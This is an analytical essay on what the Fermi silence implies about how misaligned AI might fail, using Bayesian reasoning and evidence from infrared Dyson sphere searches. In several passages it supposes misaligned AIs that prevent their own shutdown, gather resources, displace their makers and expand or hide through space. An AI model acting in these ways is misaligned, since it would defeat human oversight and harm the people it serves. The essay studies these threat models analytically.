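# What the silence of the sky implies about how AI could fail

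## What is the silence, and why would it say anything about AI?

The Fermi paradox is that the universe has had ample room and time for technological civilizations to arise and spread, yet nobody has found a trace of one. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch, "Where is everybody?" The age of the Milky Way makes the question hard to dismiss. According to Centauri Dreams (2013), a site about interstellar flight, several researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed that a civilization could colonize the whole galaxy in a million years or less. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so a civilization with a head start of one percent of that age would have had time to colonize it about a hundred times over.

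The *Fermi silence* is the absence of any confirmed sign of extraterrestrial technology. It includes both the lack of radio signals and the untouched state of our own region of space. Aliens might have no interest in broadcasting, but it is harder to explain why none have taken the solar system apart for materials or settled the Earth before humans evolved. The untouched state of our region is more useful than the radio silence for thinking about how AI could fail.

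### A filter behind us or ahead of us

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) turned the paradox into an argument about the human future. He began with the reasons to expect life to spread, which have little to do with what most aliens would want. Life on Earth moves into every niche it can reach, and a few willing individuals are enough to start. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, competing peoples in Europe explored instead. So a civilization in which nearly everyone prefers to stay home will still expand if it leaves some of its members free to go. Colonists would also be detectable, because they would want energy and raw materials, and a settlement that gathers a large share of a star's output changes how the star looks from far away.

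Hanson gave our descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of starting to expand visibly through space within a million years. Yet none of the billion trillion stars in our observable past seems to have produced such an expansion. He divided the path to one into nine steps: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, our present position, and a "colonization explosion". Biologists and technologists have plausible stories that make each step look passable, but at least one of those stories must be wrong. The *Great Filter* is whatever step or steps stop nearly all matter from giving rise to life that expands visibly through space.

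What the silence implies for our future depends on which step in the list is the hard one. If it is a step we have already passed, such as the origin of life, then civilizations like ours are very rare and the silence gives us no reason to worry about what comes next. But if the hard step is still ahead, many civilizations have reached our stage and almost none got further, and we have no obvious reason to think we will be an exception. *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* calls these cases the Early and Late Great Filter. The silence sets a minimum for the total difficulty of all the steps, so evidence that the earlier steps were easy should make us expect the later ones to be harder. This is why Hanson said that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, and why the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Centauri Dreams reports, hoped that the Curiosity rover would find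 no life on Mars.

Even a small remainder of the filter is alarming. In a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson worked with a figure of more than 10<sup>20</sup> visible old stars, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilization. That puts a star's chance of doing so at roughly one in 10<sup>20</sup> or lower, or twenty factors of ten. If eighteen of those factors are behind us and two remain, our chance of ever expanding is one in a hundred. The other ninety-nine cases need not all be extinctions, because a civilization that survives forever but always stops its would-be colonists also fails to pass the filter.

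### Misaligned AI, and why it might want the stars

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Older writing calls it "unfriendly AI", or UFAI. Gregory Lewis's post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012) sets out the usual worry for newcomers in three steps: machines will surpass humans in every intellectual domain, they will then displace humans as the dominant force on the planet, and almost all of the machines we might build, even with good intentions, will be bad for us.

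The last step draws the most criticism. A critic of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on Econlib (2016), objected that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason for alarm, since no creature or group, including humanity, is automatically nice. The critic would accept a weaker premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. That premise is enough here, because the Fermi silence bears on what happens after a misaligned AI wins, and we can ask about that without settling how likely it is to win.

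The common expectation is that an AI that ruins its makers' future would go on to gather resources, even if it were neither hostile nor ambitious. An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, which need more matter and energy. One whose only goal is to keep a single object safe could do that better with a wide perimeter and many backups. Switching off either AI would end its project, so each has a reason to prevent that. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) adds that a smarter-than-human AI would plausibly be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals. Nearly all the matter and energy within reach is in space rather than on Earth, so such an AI might also colonize space.

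*Expansionary misaligned AI* escapes its makers' control, displaces them and then spreads visibly through space. In a *quiet AI failure*, AI destroys a civilization but leaves nothing for distant astronomers to see. This could happen if the AI's goal requires nothing outside its home system, such as keeping its own reward signal at the maximum. The silence might change the *mix of failure modes*, which is how probability is divided among these two failures and catastrophes unrelated to AI.

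### What an empty trap proves

To say how much the silence changes it, one needs a rule for learning from things that fail to appear. Bayes' rule does this most simply in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other.

Something is eating the blankets in an attic, and the owner thinks mice and moths are equally likely culprits. She sets a mousetrap that would catch a mouse on 70 percent of nights if there were mice, and that never catches moths. In the morning the trap is empty. The probability of an empty trap was 0.3 if mice are to blame and 1 if moths are, so the Bayes factor for mice over moths is 0.3. The empty trap therefore lowers the odds of mice from 1:1 to 0.3:1, and their probability from 50 percent to about 23 percent.

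If each night is an independent trial, three empty nights give a Bayes factor of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, and the probability of mice falls below 3 percent. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the trap was to catch a mouse if there were mice in the attic. If she forgot to set the trap, it would be empty whichever animal was there, so the Bayes factor is exactly 1 and her estimate should stay where it was the evening before.

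Expansionary misaligned AI is the mouse in this comparison, and quiet AI failures are among the moths. Each night stands for another civilization that had the chance to build such an AI. Nobody knows how many of these civilizations there were, and most of the disagreement about the argument is over that number.

### Where the argument came from

The argument entered the debate in 2010. Early that year, Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday* (2010) that our own existence implies that much of the filter lies ahead. She then finished an undergraduate honours thesis on the implications of our existence for the filter, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), at the Australian National University. The thesis unsettled Hanson, who responded in November with the post "Beware Future Filters", in which he asked what catastrophe a large future filter could be. He expected many readers to answer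 "unfriendly AI". Crediting Grace with the point, he replied that a powerful AI that leaves its mark on the universe cannot be part of a future filter, because "we'd see the paperclips out there". The paperclips come from a stock thought experiment about an AI that turns all available matter into them. In another post, which Lewis quotes, Hanson wrote that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

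Hanson used the same test to rule out other items on his list. Descendants whose values drift away from ours would still expand, and so would a fast-spreading swarm of self-copying nanomachines. The remaining candidates were a slow or weak version of the swarm, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian order that ends growth, and unfriendly aliens. All of these seemed unlikely to him. He concluded that almost all of the filter is probably in our past, perhaps at the origin of life, but said he would not risk the future on that conclusion. He advised building more and better refuges, since people in them could survive a plague or a war.

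Grace published her version a day after Hanson's post, under the title "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters". *SIA says AI is no big threat* gives the reasoning step by step. Suppose that Earth is going to produce an AI that remakes the reachable universe to suit its goals. Our star will then have passed the *entire* Great Filter, just as it would if humans colonized the galaxy themselves. If an earlier civilization nearby had produced such an AI, it would already have remade our region, which appears untouched. So we would have to be the first, with all of the filter behind us. Any reason to think that part of the filter lies ahead is therefore a reason to think such an AI is less likely. The same argument applies to peaceful colonization, because we see no sign of that in the sky either.

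Lewis later pressed the point into a direct opposition between believing in a late filter and believing that unfriendly AI is the main danger.

The contrary idea, that AI is the Great Filter, is older than Grace's objection and has persisted since. Bostrom included AI among his candidate filters in 2008. A more recent article on Centauri Dreams discusses machine intelligence in space and takes the absence of galaxy-spanning civilizations as support for a filter that halts technical civilizations within a few centuries. For AI to be that filter, it would have to destroy its makers almost every time and then almost never spread through space. *AI x-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2023) defends a link between AI catastrophe and the silence, but concedes that unfriendly AI is not a normal filter.

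One defense of the idea is that the machines might move too fast to be seen coming. A commenter under Lewis's post calculated that machines traveling at 99.9 percent of the speed of light would cross the galaxy, which is 100,000 light-years wide, only about a hundred years behind their own light. A young civilization would have almost no time to notice them. Its sky would look empty until shortly before they arrived, so an empty sky would tell us very little. Another commenter's answer seems right as far as it goes. If civilizations were common and such waves of machines were routine, the galaxy would have filled up long ago, and the great majority of civilizations that saw empty skies would have lived much earlier in its history than we do. High speed therefore doesn't explain why no wave has reached us in billions of years.

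### Two conditionals

How much we can infer from the silence depends on two quantities. The first is M, the number of other human-stage civilizations that arose near enough and early enough that we would know by now if they had expanded. A *human-stage civilization* is one at roughly our present level of technology. M excludes civilizations in galaxies so remote that their light has yet to reach us, as well as any that reached our stage last century on the far side of the Milky Way.

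Let q be the probability that a human-stage civilization leads to visible expansion, whether by its own people, by AI that serves them, or by misaligned AI. This definition combines all three because an untouched solar system shows only that no expanding power came through, not who would have controlled one. The chance of expansionary misaligned AI is one part of q, so it can be no larger than q.

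If human-stage civilizations are common, M is large, so q must be tiny; otherwise someone's expansion would have reached us. Civilizations at our stage must then very rarely produce expansionary misaligned AI. To the extent that we resemble those civilizations, we should assign less of the probability of disaster to expansionary misaligned AI and more to quiet AI failures and causes other than AI.

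If human-stage civilizations are rare, M is zero or close to it, and the sky would be silent whatever the value of q. Even if every civilization that reached our stage ended in a galaxy-eating AI, we would see nothing, because there were none in range. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* makes the general point that as long as an early filter was reasonably probable beforehand, the lack of visible aliens cannot provide a very large Bayes factor about late ones. In this case, the silence leaves the relative probabilities of AI failure modes almost unchanged.

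## Which AI failures would we see, and which would stay quiet?

The silence is evidence against an outcome only if that outcome, repeated by many civilizations, would have left something for us to notice. Telescopes could have picked up heat from engineering around other stars or across other galaxies. Someone could also have reached the solar system at any time in the past few billion years and taken the planets apart. Neither has happened, so the Fermi silence consists of two observations, a *silent sky* and an *untouched region*.

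The silent sky and our untouched region can mislead us in different ways. The evidence from the sky depends on our instruments and how we interpret their data, and we see a distant galaxy as it was millions of years ago. The evidence from our region requires hardly any instruments, because humans could not have evolved on a planet that someone had already dismantled. But it bears only on expanders who had time to get here, and it doesn't rule out a small dead machine on the far side of the Moon.

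### Five outcomes for a civilization like ours

Suppose that many human-stage civilizations arose within range of us and typically met the same outcome. The table gives rough judgments of how probable each observation would then be. If no civilizations arose within range, every entry would be 1.

| Typical outcome | Probability of a silent sky | Probability of an untouched region |
|---|---|---|
| Expansionary misaligned AI | Near 0, unless it travels at almost light speed | Near 0 |
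| Visible expansion by the people or by aligned AI | Near 0, with the same exception | Near 0, slightly higher if the expanders spare living worlds |
| Quiet AI failure | Near 1 | Near 1, but uncertain if the AI spreads by small probes |
| Non-AI catastrophe | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Survival without expansion | High | High, if the restraint lasts |

An AI that turns solar systems into computers and a federation of contented settlers would both capture starlight and radiate the leftover energy as infrared, which would look much the same in either case. Both would also have had ample time to reach us. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) estimates that even at one percent of light speed, a probe crosses the galaxy's disk in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. The silence therefore lowers the probability of both outcomes by about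 the same factor and is almost no evidence for one over the other.

A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* wondered whether we live inside territory that an earlier species' AI controls, and whether that AI lets young civilizations reach our level but not colonize galaxies. An AI might do this if it had some concern for other life, but not if it valued only raw material. But if the AI used the neighboring stars, we should see the resulting heat, and if it left every star alone, its expansion would hardly count as visible.

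A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic leaves ruins that nobody can see from another star. Such a disaster keeps a civilization quiet only if it strikes before the civilization has self-sufficient settlements around several stars. After that, a plague at home leaves the other settlements free to keep expanding.

A civilization that survives without expanding is harder to miss than one that dies out, because it has to keep choosing not to expand. Ivliev reviews several reasons why it might. Advanced societies could turn inward to ever denser computation, or find that fast growth leads to collapse. Sergey Popov proposes, in a 2026 article that Ivliev discusses, that civilizations will hand their big decisions to AI, which will see no point in a galactic empire built for prestige. Ivliev replies that civilizations need not share values, and that a single old one that wanted backups could seed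 a large region within a few million years. Unless interstellar travel is impossible for everyone, the sky stays silent only if nearly all civilizations hold back for nearly all of their history. A civilization that stays home might also build a large energy collector around its own star, which we could detect if it were close enough.

### How an AI failure could stay quiet

The scenario that assumes the least about AI is *AI-assisted extinction with no successor*, since the AI need not be very capable or have any goals of its own. It might help someone design a pathogen, or automated weapons might turn a crisis into a war. The AI then stops working when the power stations fail. Ivliev describes Michael Garrett's proposal that rapid AI development ends or destabilizes civilizations before they can live securely on more than one planet. From a distance, this kind of extinction looks exactly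 like a non-AI catastrophe, so we cannot use the silence to judge which is more likely.

Alternatively, *an AI could take over and then stop*. One commenter under Lewis's post imagined an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the sun lasts. It puts everyone into permanent artificial bliss, blows up the sun, and shuts down, its task complete. Another replied that an AI maximizing the *probability* of success wouldn't shut down, because the explosion might have failed or aliens might restore the sun, and a few probes could guard against both. So the AI stops only if some level of success is good enough, or if its goal becomes impossible to pursue. A third commenter gave an example of an AI whose goal becomes impossible. It needs living humans but isn't allowed to create any, so it has nothing left to do once they are all dead.

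*An AI with local or bounded goals* keeps running after it wins, but none of its goals concern anything far away. One example is an AI that holds its own reward signal at the maximum. It could still have reasons to expand, because the signal needs power and protection. A commenter argued that mass and energy are so useful for almost any goal that programmers would have to penalize gathering them. The commenter concluded that an AI that leaves the stars alone is "probably already someone's attempted FAI" (friendly AI). If that is right, this type of quiet failure comes mostly from near misses, in which the makers limited the AI's ambitions but failed to make it good for them.

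Quiet AI failure can explain the silence in a crowded region only if almost every AI that takes control stays quiet. Suppose that a thousand civilizations in range lost control to AI, and that 99 percent of the AIs had purely local goals. The other ten would expand, and we would probably know about at least one of them.

### Spreading without being seen

The untouched region may be poor evidence against an AI that spreads without visible engineering. Ivliev describes how stable civilizations that use AI to run industry in space could spread this way, but his arithmetic would be the same for an AI that had displaced its makers.

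He starts with a probe of 10 kilograms moving at one percent of light speed. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer near Earth's orbit in nine hours. About 10,000 target systems lie within 100 light-years, so a program lasting 10,000 years would need to launch only one probe a year. If each successful probe builds two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years, without anyone needing to enclose a star.

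Ivliev expects the probes to be small, mostly dormant, and under strict limits on copying, because uncontrolled copying is dangerous. He expects their owners to send them anyway, and gives the condition for doing so as pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization with no backup elsewhere, V is the value the civilization places on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its energy budget that the probes would use. Because c is tiny, even a modest concern for survival is enough to justify sending them. An AI with local goals would have the same reason to put copies of itself, or of whatever it is protecting, around other stars.

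His case for sending probes is stronger than his case for quiet ones. He rejects universal non-expansion because civilizations differ in their values and a small minority would expand anyway. By the same reasoning, a small minority would want to use the starlight. An AI that wants as many proofs or paperclips as possible would not leave most of that energy unused. So if many civilizations are able to expand, some of them should be loud.

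Oscar Cunningham, a commenter under Lewis's post, suggested that several powers could be silently colonizing the galaxy, each afraid that an older one will notice and destroy it. Another commenter modeled this as a game with 100 players in separate rooms. One player is the strongest, but nobody knows which one. If the strongest player expands, it wins a large prize and everyone else gets nothing. If it hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing.

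When all the others hide, expanding offers a one in a hundred chance of the large prize, so a player should hide if the small prize is worth more than a hundredth of the large one. When all the others expand, hiding is the worse choice. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where everyone hides and one where everyone expands, and a galaxy won't necessarily end up in the first. A critic in the same exchange added that it is hard to expand while hiding, since anyone who harvests suns gives off heat that is hard to conceal. A hidden expansion would have to look much like Ivliev's, with little mass and power.

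We have hardly looked for machines of that size. Ivliev describes the search for alien artifacts as underdeveloped, and a small inactive object could lie unnoticed on the Moon, on an asteroid, or in a stable orbit. He still considers the lack of known artifacts evidence, and prefers the explanation that no old civilization with this ability arose close enough to reach us. That evidence is much weaker than the evidence against an AI that takes planets apart.

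### What the searches exclude

Most searches for large-scale engineering look for *Dyson spheres*, which the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors that captures some or all of a star's light. This makes the star look dimmer than it should in visible light, and brighter in the infrared because the captured energy leaves as heat after use.

The largest well-known search for whole galaxies of this kind is the Ĝ survey (G-HAT, for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies). Its astronomers examined about 100,000 galaxies in data from WISE, an infrared space telescope, and found none that was turning more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. This is good evidence that galaxies full of machines using nearly all their starlight are rare. It does not exclude a galaxy whose occupants use a third of the light, or one that an AI began to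 fill after the light we see left it.

Within the Milky Way, astronomers can examine individual stars. In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues searched a sample of about five million within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light-years. They modeled each Dyson sphere with two numbers, its temperature and its covering factor:

γ = luminosity of the sphere ÷ original luminosity of the star

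The search was limited to structures that intercept at least a tenth of their star's light (a covering factor of 0.1) and have temperatures from 100 to 700 kelvin, because structures that intercept less light or are colder would be hard to detect with WISE.

The team first required a detection in both of WISE's longer-wavelength bands, which left about 320,000 stars. They compared these with 220,745 simulated combinations of star and Dyson sphere, and about 11,000 stars fitted well enough to keep. A neural network then removed stars in dusty nebulae, and further checks removed weak signals, young stars, and images in which two objects blended. Seven candidates remained, all M dwarfs, which are small, cool, and very common stars.

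Follow-up studies have weakened the case for the candidates. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) compared their positions with five radio surveys and found radio sources near three of them, A, B, and G. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos*, used two networks of radio telescopes to examine the source near G and found the compact, extremely bright core of an active galaxy several arcseconds from the star. The shorter-wavelength infrared light came from the star's position, but the excess at longer wavelengths came from the galaxy's position.

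In 2025 the James Webb Space Telescope observed candidates D and E, neither of which had a known radio source. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. WISE's longer-wavelength images have a resolution of only 6 to 12 arcseconds, so each star and the galaxy behind it had appeared as a single object. The galaxy behind D seems to contain a dust-covered, actively feeding black hole, and the one behind E is forming stars rapidly.

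The remaining candidates probably have similar explanations. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) examines older images of nine stars: the original candidates except G, and three later additions, H, I, and J. The paper reports significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H, and J. Candidates D and I showed no obvious contamination. But Webb then revealed a galaxy behind D, so a clean result from older images is little reason to take candidate I more seriously than the rest.

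In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the stars themselves and found ordinary M dwarfs with no clear explanation for the extra infrared, as we would expect if it came from something else. The coincidences also look less strange in a search of five million stars, where a one-in-a-million accident should happen about five times.

None of this shows that Dyson spheres are absent from the galaxy. A search that picks out the best candidates discards many stars without ruling out Dyson spheres around them. An earlier Hephaistos study, which Suazo and colleagues summarize, used more than 100 million stars to set upper limits on partial Dyson spheres. In the most favorable case, no more than about one star in 100,000 could have one. Even if that limit held throughout the Milky Way, which has at least 100 billion stars, it would allow a million partial Dyson spheres.

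We can rule out that expansionary AI has already filled our galaxy with much less than a full census of its stars. If it had, collectors would surround a large share of them, including those within 1,000 light-years, and we would not need to hunt for seven doubtful cases among five million. The solar system would probably have been taken over too, so the infrared searches mostly confirm what our untouched region already implied about this galaxy. We learn more from them about places from which nobody could have reached us yet, especially other galaxies, and about isolated structures whose builders never left home.

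### When the machines travel almost as fast as their light

We can see an expansion coming only during the gap between the arrival of its light and the arrival of its machines. If it starts at a distance D and moves at speed v, the gap lasts

D/v − D/c,

where c is the speed of light. For an expansion that starts 100,000 light-years away, the gap is 100,000 years at half the speed of light, against the hundred or so that the commenter under Lewis's post calculated for 99.9 percent. *Once we can see them, it's too late*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, describes how Hanson drew the natural conclusion. A civilization that is serious about spreading would push its technology to the physical limit, and would look from outside like a sphere growing at nearly the speed of light.

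In a simple model, expansions begin at a steady rate throughout space and spread at speed v, and the universe itself does not expand. Among the expansions whose first light has reached us, the fraction whose machines have also reached us is (v/c)³, where c is the speed of light. At half the speed of light, that fraction is one in eight, so for every expansion that had arrived we should see seven more on the way. At 99.9 percent of the speed of light, the fraction is 99.7 percent, and almost none would be on the way. If expansions are that fast, a silent sky is roughly what we should expect in any place that none has reached.

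But speed makes the untouched region more surprising, because faster machines could have reached us from more of the universe. In the comments on Lewis's post, the commenter who proposed near-light-speed expansion answered that we could only find ourselves in a place that nobody has consumed. Another compared the missing AIs to giant asteroids, since nobody observes the one that kills everybody. They are right that no one could observe their planet being consumed before they evolved. But this doesn't explain why we live so late and still see an empty sky, and the original commenter conceded that our apparent lateness was "worrying". How worrying it is depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist.

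He also assumed that the probes could stop. He noted that particle accelerators already push particles far closer to light speed than his proposal required, but nobody in the exchange had a convincing way to slow a probe down on arrival. If the practical limit is nearer to half the speed of light, the silent sky regains most of its strength as evidence.

### Allowing for a mistake we would not notice

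We might also misidentify what we see. In Suazo and colleagues' model, a star with a partial Dyson sphere has exactly the same brightness at every wavelength as a star with a thin disk of warm dust. Astronomers reasonably assume dust unless something rules it out. If large-scale engineering usually resembles dust, they could record it for decades and mistake it for a natural object.

One commenter under Lewis's post suggested that a powerful AI may have engulfed our region long ago, and that what we call the laws of physics are a by-product of its work. He added that the fact that physics has laws should not make us much more confident in this idea. If it were true, we would be mistaken about the sky in a way that more telescope time would not correct.

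Suppose that, before looking, we give probability f to a systematic failure of this kind, in which we would report silence whatever was out there. Suppose also that the failure is equally likely under each hypothesis we are comparing. Then

probability after the silence = w × (probability with no update) + (1 − w) × (probability with the full update).

The weight w is the probability, *after* the silence, that our observations have failed. It is usually larger than f, because a failure guarantees silence and working observations do not. If s is the average probability of silence when our observations work, then

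w = f / (f + (1 − f)s).

In the attic example, mice and moths start out equally likely, and the trap is empty for three nights. If the trap is known to work, the probability of mice falls to 2.6 percent. If there was initially a 10 percent chance that the trap was broken the whole time, the empty nights raise that chance to about 18 percent, and the probability of mice falls only to 11 percent. More empty nights would barely lower it further. The Bayes factor for mice can't fall below 0.1, the initial chance that the trap was broken, so the probability of mice can't fall below about 9 percent.

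If the owner had started out 99 percent sure that she had mice, the same three nights would leave her 75 percent sure that the trap was broken and still 92 percent sure that she had mice. Someone convinced that the galaxy is full of expansionary AI could likewise respond to the silence mainly by doubting the astronomers.

The size of that doubt depends on the observation. For the silent sky, an f of around one in ten is not absurd, because dust can look much like a Dyson sphere. For the untouched region, f should be much smaller, because we would have to live among the works of an AI that had taken everything and mistake them for wild planets and unused sunlight. Deliberate camouflage is more likely under some hypotheses than others, so it should be handled separately, by counting an AI that hides its work among the quiet failures from the start.

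## If civilizations are common, how far does the silence shift the mix?

Suppose we knew that M other human-stage civilizations had arisen within range of us and that none had expanded. Nobody knows M, and it may well be zero, but assuming a value lets us work out how much we could learn from the silence if civilizations were common.

### The probability of silence

Each civilization leads to visible expansion with probability q. If their fates are independent, like the nights in the attic, the probability that none of them expands is

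probability of silence = (1 − q)<sup>M</sup>.

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, use the same kind of formula but start with N planets that could support life. Each planet develops simple life with probability r, that life leads to a civilization like ours with probability s, and that civilization expands visibly with probability q. The probability of silence is then (1 − rsq)<sup>N</sup>. A small r or s can explain the silence here, because either would make civilizations rare. If we assume that M civilizations existed, only a small q can explain it.

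When q is small, (1 − q)<sup>M</sup> is very close to e<sup>−Mq</sup>, where e is about 2.718 and Mq is the expected number of expansions. The probability of silence is about 37 percent if we expect one expansion and about 0.7 percent if we expect five. The exponential form is exact for any q if civilizations arise at random and M is their average number rather than an exact count. It also appears in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021), whose model has expansions starting at random places and times.

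If M is exactly 10 and half of all human-stage civilizations expand, then q = 0.5 and silence has a probability of 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001. If instead one in a thousand expands, then q = 0.001 and silence has a probability of 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.99. Silence therefore favors the lower value of q by a Bayes factor of about 1,000. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two values should end up giving the higher one a probability of about 0.1 percent.

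The factor of 1,000 depends on there being exactly ten civilizations and on our noticing every expansion. If ten is only the average number of civilizations, the factor drops to about 147, because there might by chance have been only a few. If instead each expansion has an independent 20 percent chance of escaping our notice, we replace q with 0.8q, and the factor becomes about 164. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) distinguishes such independent misses from a systematic failure that would hide every civilization at once. More civilizations can make up for independent misses, but not for a systematic failure.

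Some published models require a q lower than 0.001. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides civilizations into "loud" ones, which expand and change the look of the space they occupy, and "quiet" ones, which are much harder to see. If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, we should expect even one other quiet civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations become loud. That figure depends on the paper's explanation of why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe, as well as on the silence.

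Sandberg and colleagues point out that even if 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves, that would do little to resolve the Fermi paradox. If the remaining 1 percent expand, the chance of silence is about even with 69 civilizations in range and about one in 23,000 with 1,000 in range.

The low value of q says nothing about *why* civilizations fail to expand. Imagine three people who consider the same ten neighbors:

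- Alice thinks that half of all civilizations lose control to AI, that all of those AIs expand, and that nobody else does. Her q is 0.5.
- Bob agrees that half lose control to AI, but thinks that only one in 500 of the AIs expands. His q is 0.001.
- Carol thinks that hardly anyone loses control to AI, and that nearly every civilization dies of plague or war first. Her q is also 0.001.

Alice and Bob agree on how often AI ruins its makers, but the silence favors Bob's view over Alice's by a factor of about 1,000. It is no evidence for Bob's view over Carol's, even though they disagree about nearly everything that matters for AI policy.

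In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller builds Bayesian models on the conflict between Alice's kind of AI and a late filter. He assumes that we face at most one of two perils, the Great Filter and unfriendly AI, so evidence for either counts against the other. He concludes that humanity should possibly be more optimistic with convincing evidence for both than for only one. The assumption can fail if Bob is right, because AIs that stay quiet can themselves be the late filter, which would make the two perils the same.

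### One imaginary case of each outcome

We are uncertain about the whole mix of outcomes, not just about which of two exact values q takes. A *Dirichlet prior* is the standard way to represent this uncertainty before updating on the silence. It is a probability distribution over all the ways of dividing 100 percent among a fixed list of outcomes.

We give each outcome a weight, which stands for a number of imaginary past cases. The probability that the next civilization will meet a given outcome is that outcome's weight divided by the total weight. When we learn what happened to a real civilization, we add one to the weight of its outcome.

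The five outcomes from before are expansionary misaligned AI, other visible expansion (by a civilization's own people or by aligned AI), quiet AI failure, non-AI catastrophe, and survival without expansion. With one imaginary case of each, the total weight is 5 and every outcome starts at 20 percent. Two of the five are visible expansions, so the average value of q starts at 40 percent.

The silence then tells us that M civilizations met one of the three quiet outcomes, but not which one. So M real cases go to the quiet outcomes as a group. The group's weight rises from 3 to 3 + M, the two expansion outcomes keep their combined weight of 2, and

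average value of q after the silence = 2 / (5 + M).

The same result follows from Bayes' rule. This prior gives q a density proportional to q(1 − q)<sup>2</sup>. Multiplying by the probability of silence gives q(1 − q)<sup>2+M</sup>, and the mean of that distribution is 2/(5 + M). Because the probability of silence depends only on q, the three quiet outcomes keep their original equal proportions.

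The table below is an illustration. The equal weights make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not an estimate of anything.

| Equal weights | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 10 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionary misaligned AI | 20% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Other visible expansion | 20% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Quiet AI failure | 20% | 22.2% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Non-AI catastrophe | 20% | 22.2% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
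| Survival without expansion | 20% | 22.2% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| *Average value of q* | 40% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 0.2% |
| *All AI catastrophe* | 40% | 38.9% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| *Quiet share of AI catastrophe* | 50% | 57% | 81% | 99.7% |

These are probabilities for the next civilization of the same kind, and they apply to us only to the extent that we resemble the other M civilizations.

With ten silent neighbors, the probability of expansionary misaligned AI falls from 20 percent to 6.7 percent. The probability of quiet AI failure rises from 20 percent to 28.9 percent, so the total probability of AI catastrophe falls only slightly, from 40 percent to 35.6 percent. The silence mainly changes which kind of AI catastrophe we should expect. Quiet failure accounts for half of the total probability before the silence is taken into account and 81 percent afterwards.

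Ten silent neighbors reduce misaligned expansion only by a factor of three, even though they gave a factor of 1,000 against q = 0.5, because the prior also covers small values of q. The silence nearly eliminates the values around 0.5, but the smaller values that remain still average about 13 percent. The average therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/M, while the probability of any one fixed value falls exponentially.

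In *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis suggested that the silence should reduce the proportion of existential risk, the risk of extinction or permanent ruin, that we attribute to AI. In this example, AI's share of the total probability of catastrophe falls from two thirds to 55 percent after ten silent neighbors. This is a modest reduction, much smaller than the fall for expansionary misaligned AI.

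### Equal weights are not neutral

Equal weights build strong assumptions into the prior, even though they look like a fair way to represent ignorance. Before any observation of the sky, this prior gives only about a six in a million chance that q is below 0.001. Someone who takes seriously the idea that interstellar travel is nearly impossible, or that civilizations nearly always collapse, would put that chance far higher.

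Verendel and Häggström raise the same objection to uniform priors in their own model. A uniform prior assigns a probability of only 10<sup>−50</sup> to r being below 10<sup>−50</sup>, although life might well need an accident that improbable to get started. They also try a *log-uniform* prior, which gives equal probability to each factor of ten. Under both priors, the expected value of q falls as the number of silent planets grows, but it starts from very different levels. They warn that there is too little data to outweigh the prior, and call all such conclusions "highly tentative".

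Suppose instead that q has a log-uniform prior between one in 10,000 and 1. Its average then starts at about 11 percent, and ten silent neighbors reduce it to 1.4 percent. The same evidence also lowered the average under the equal-weights prior, but only to 13.3 percent, about nine times as high.

### A prior that expects AI to spread

Using equal weights also means assuming that a misaligned AI is as likely to stay quiet as to expand. Many people who worry about AI would reject that assumption, because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal.

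Ivliev gives a further reason to expect expansion. He argues that the decisive threshold is the ability to run a self-extending industrial and computing system beyond the home planet with little biological involvement. A civilization that can do that no longer needs ships full of settlers to expand. He sees early steps toward it in current business plans. In June 2026, SpaceX presented a satellite for AI computing, ahead of a regulatory filing for up to a million of them. Ivliev stresses that such plans are ambitions, not engineering results. But if anything like them succeeds, an AI that seized control would inherit much of the equipment it needed to leave.

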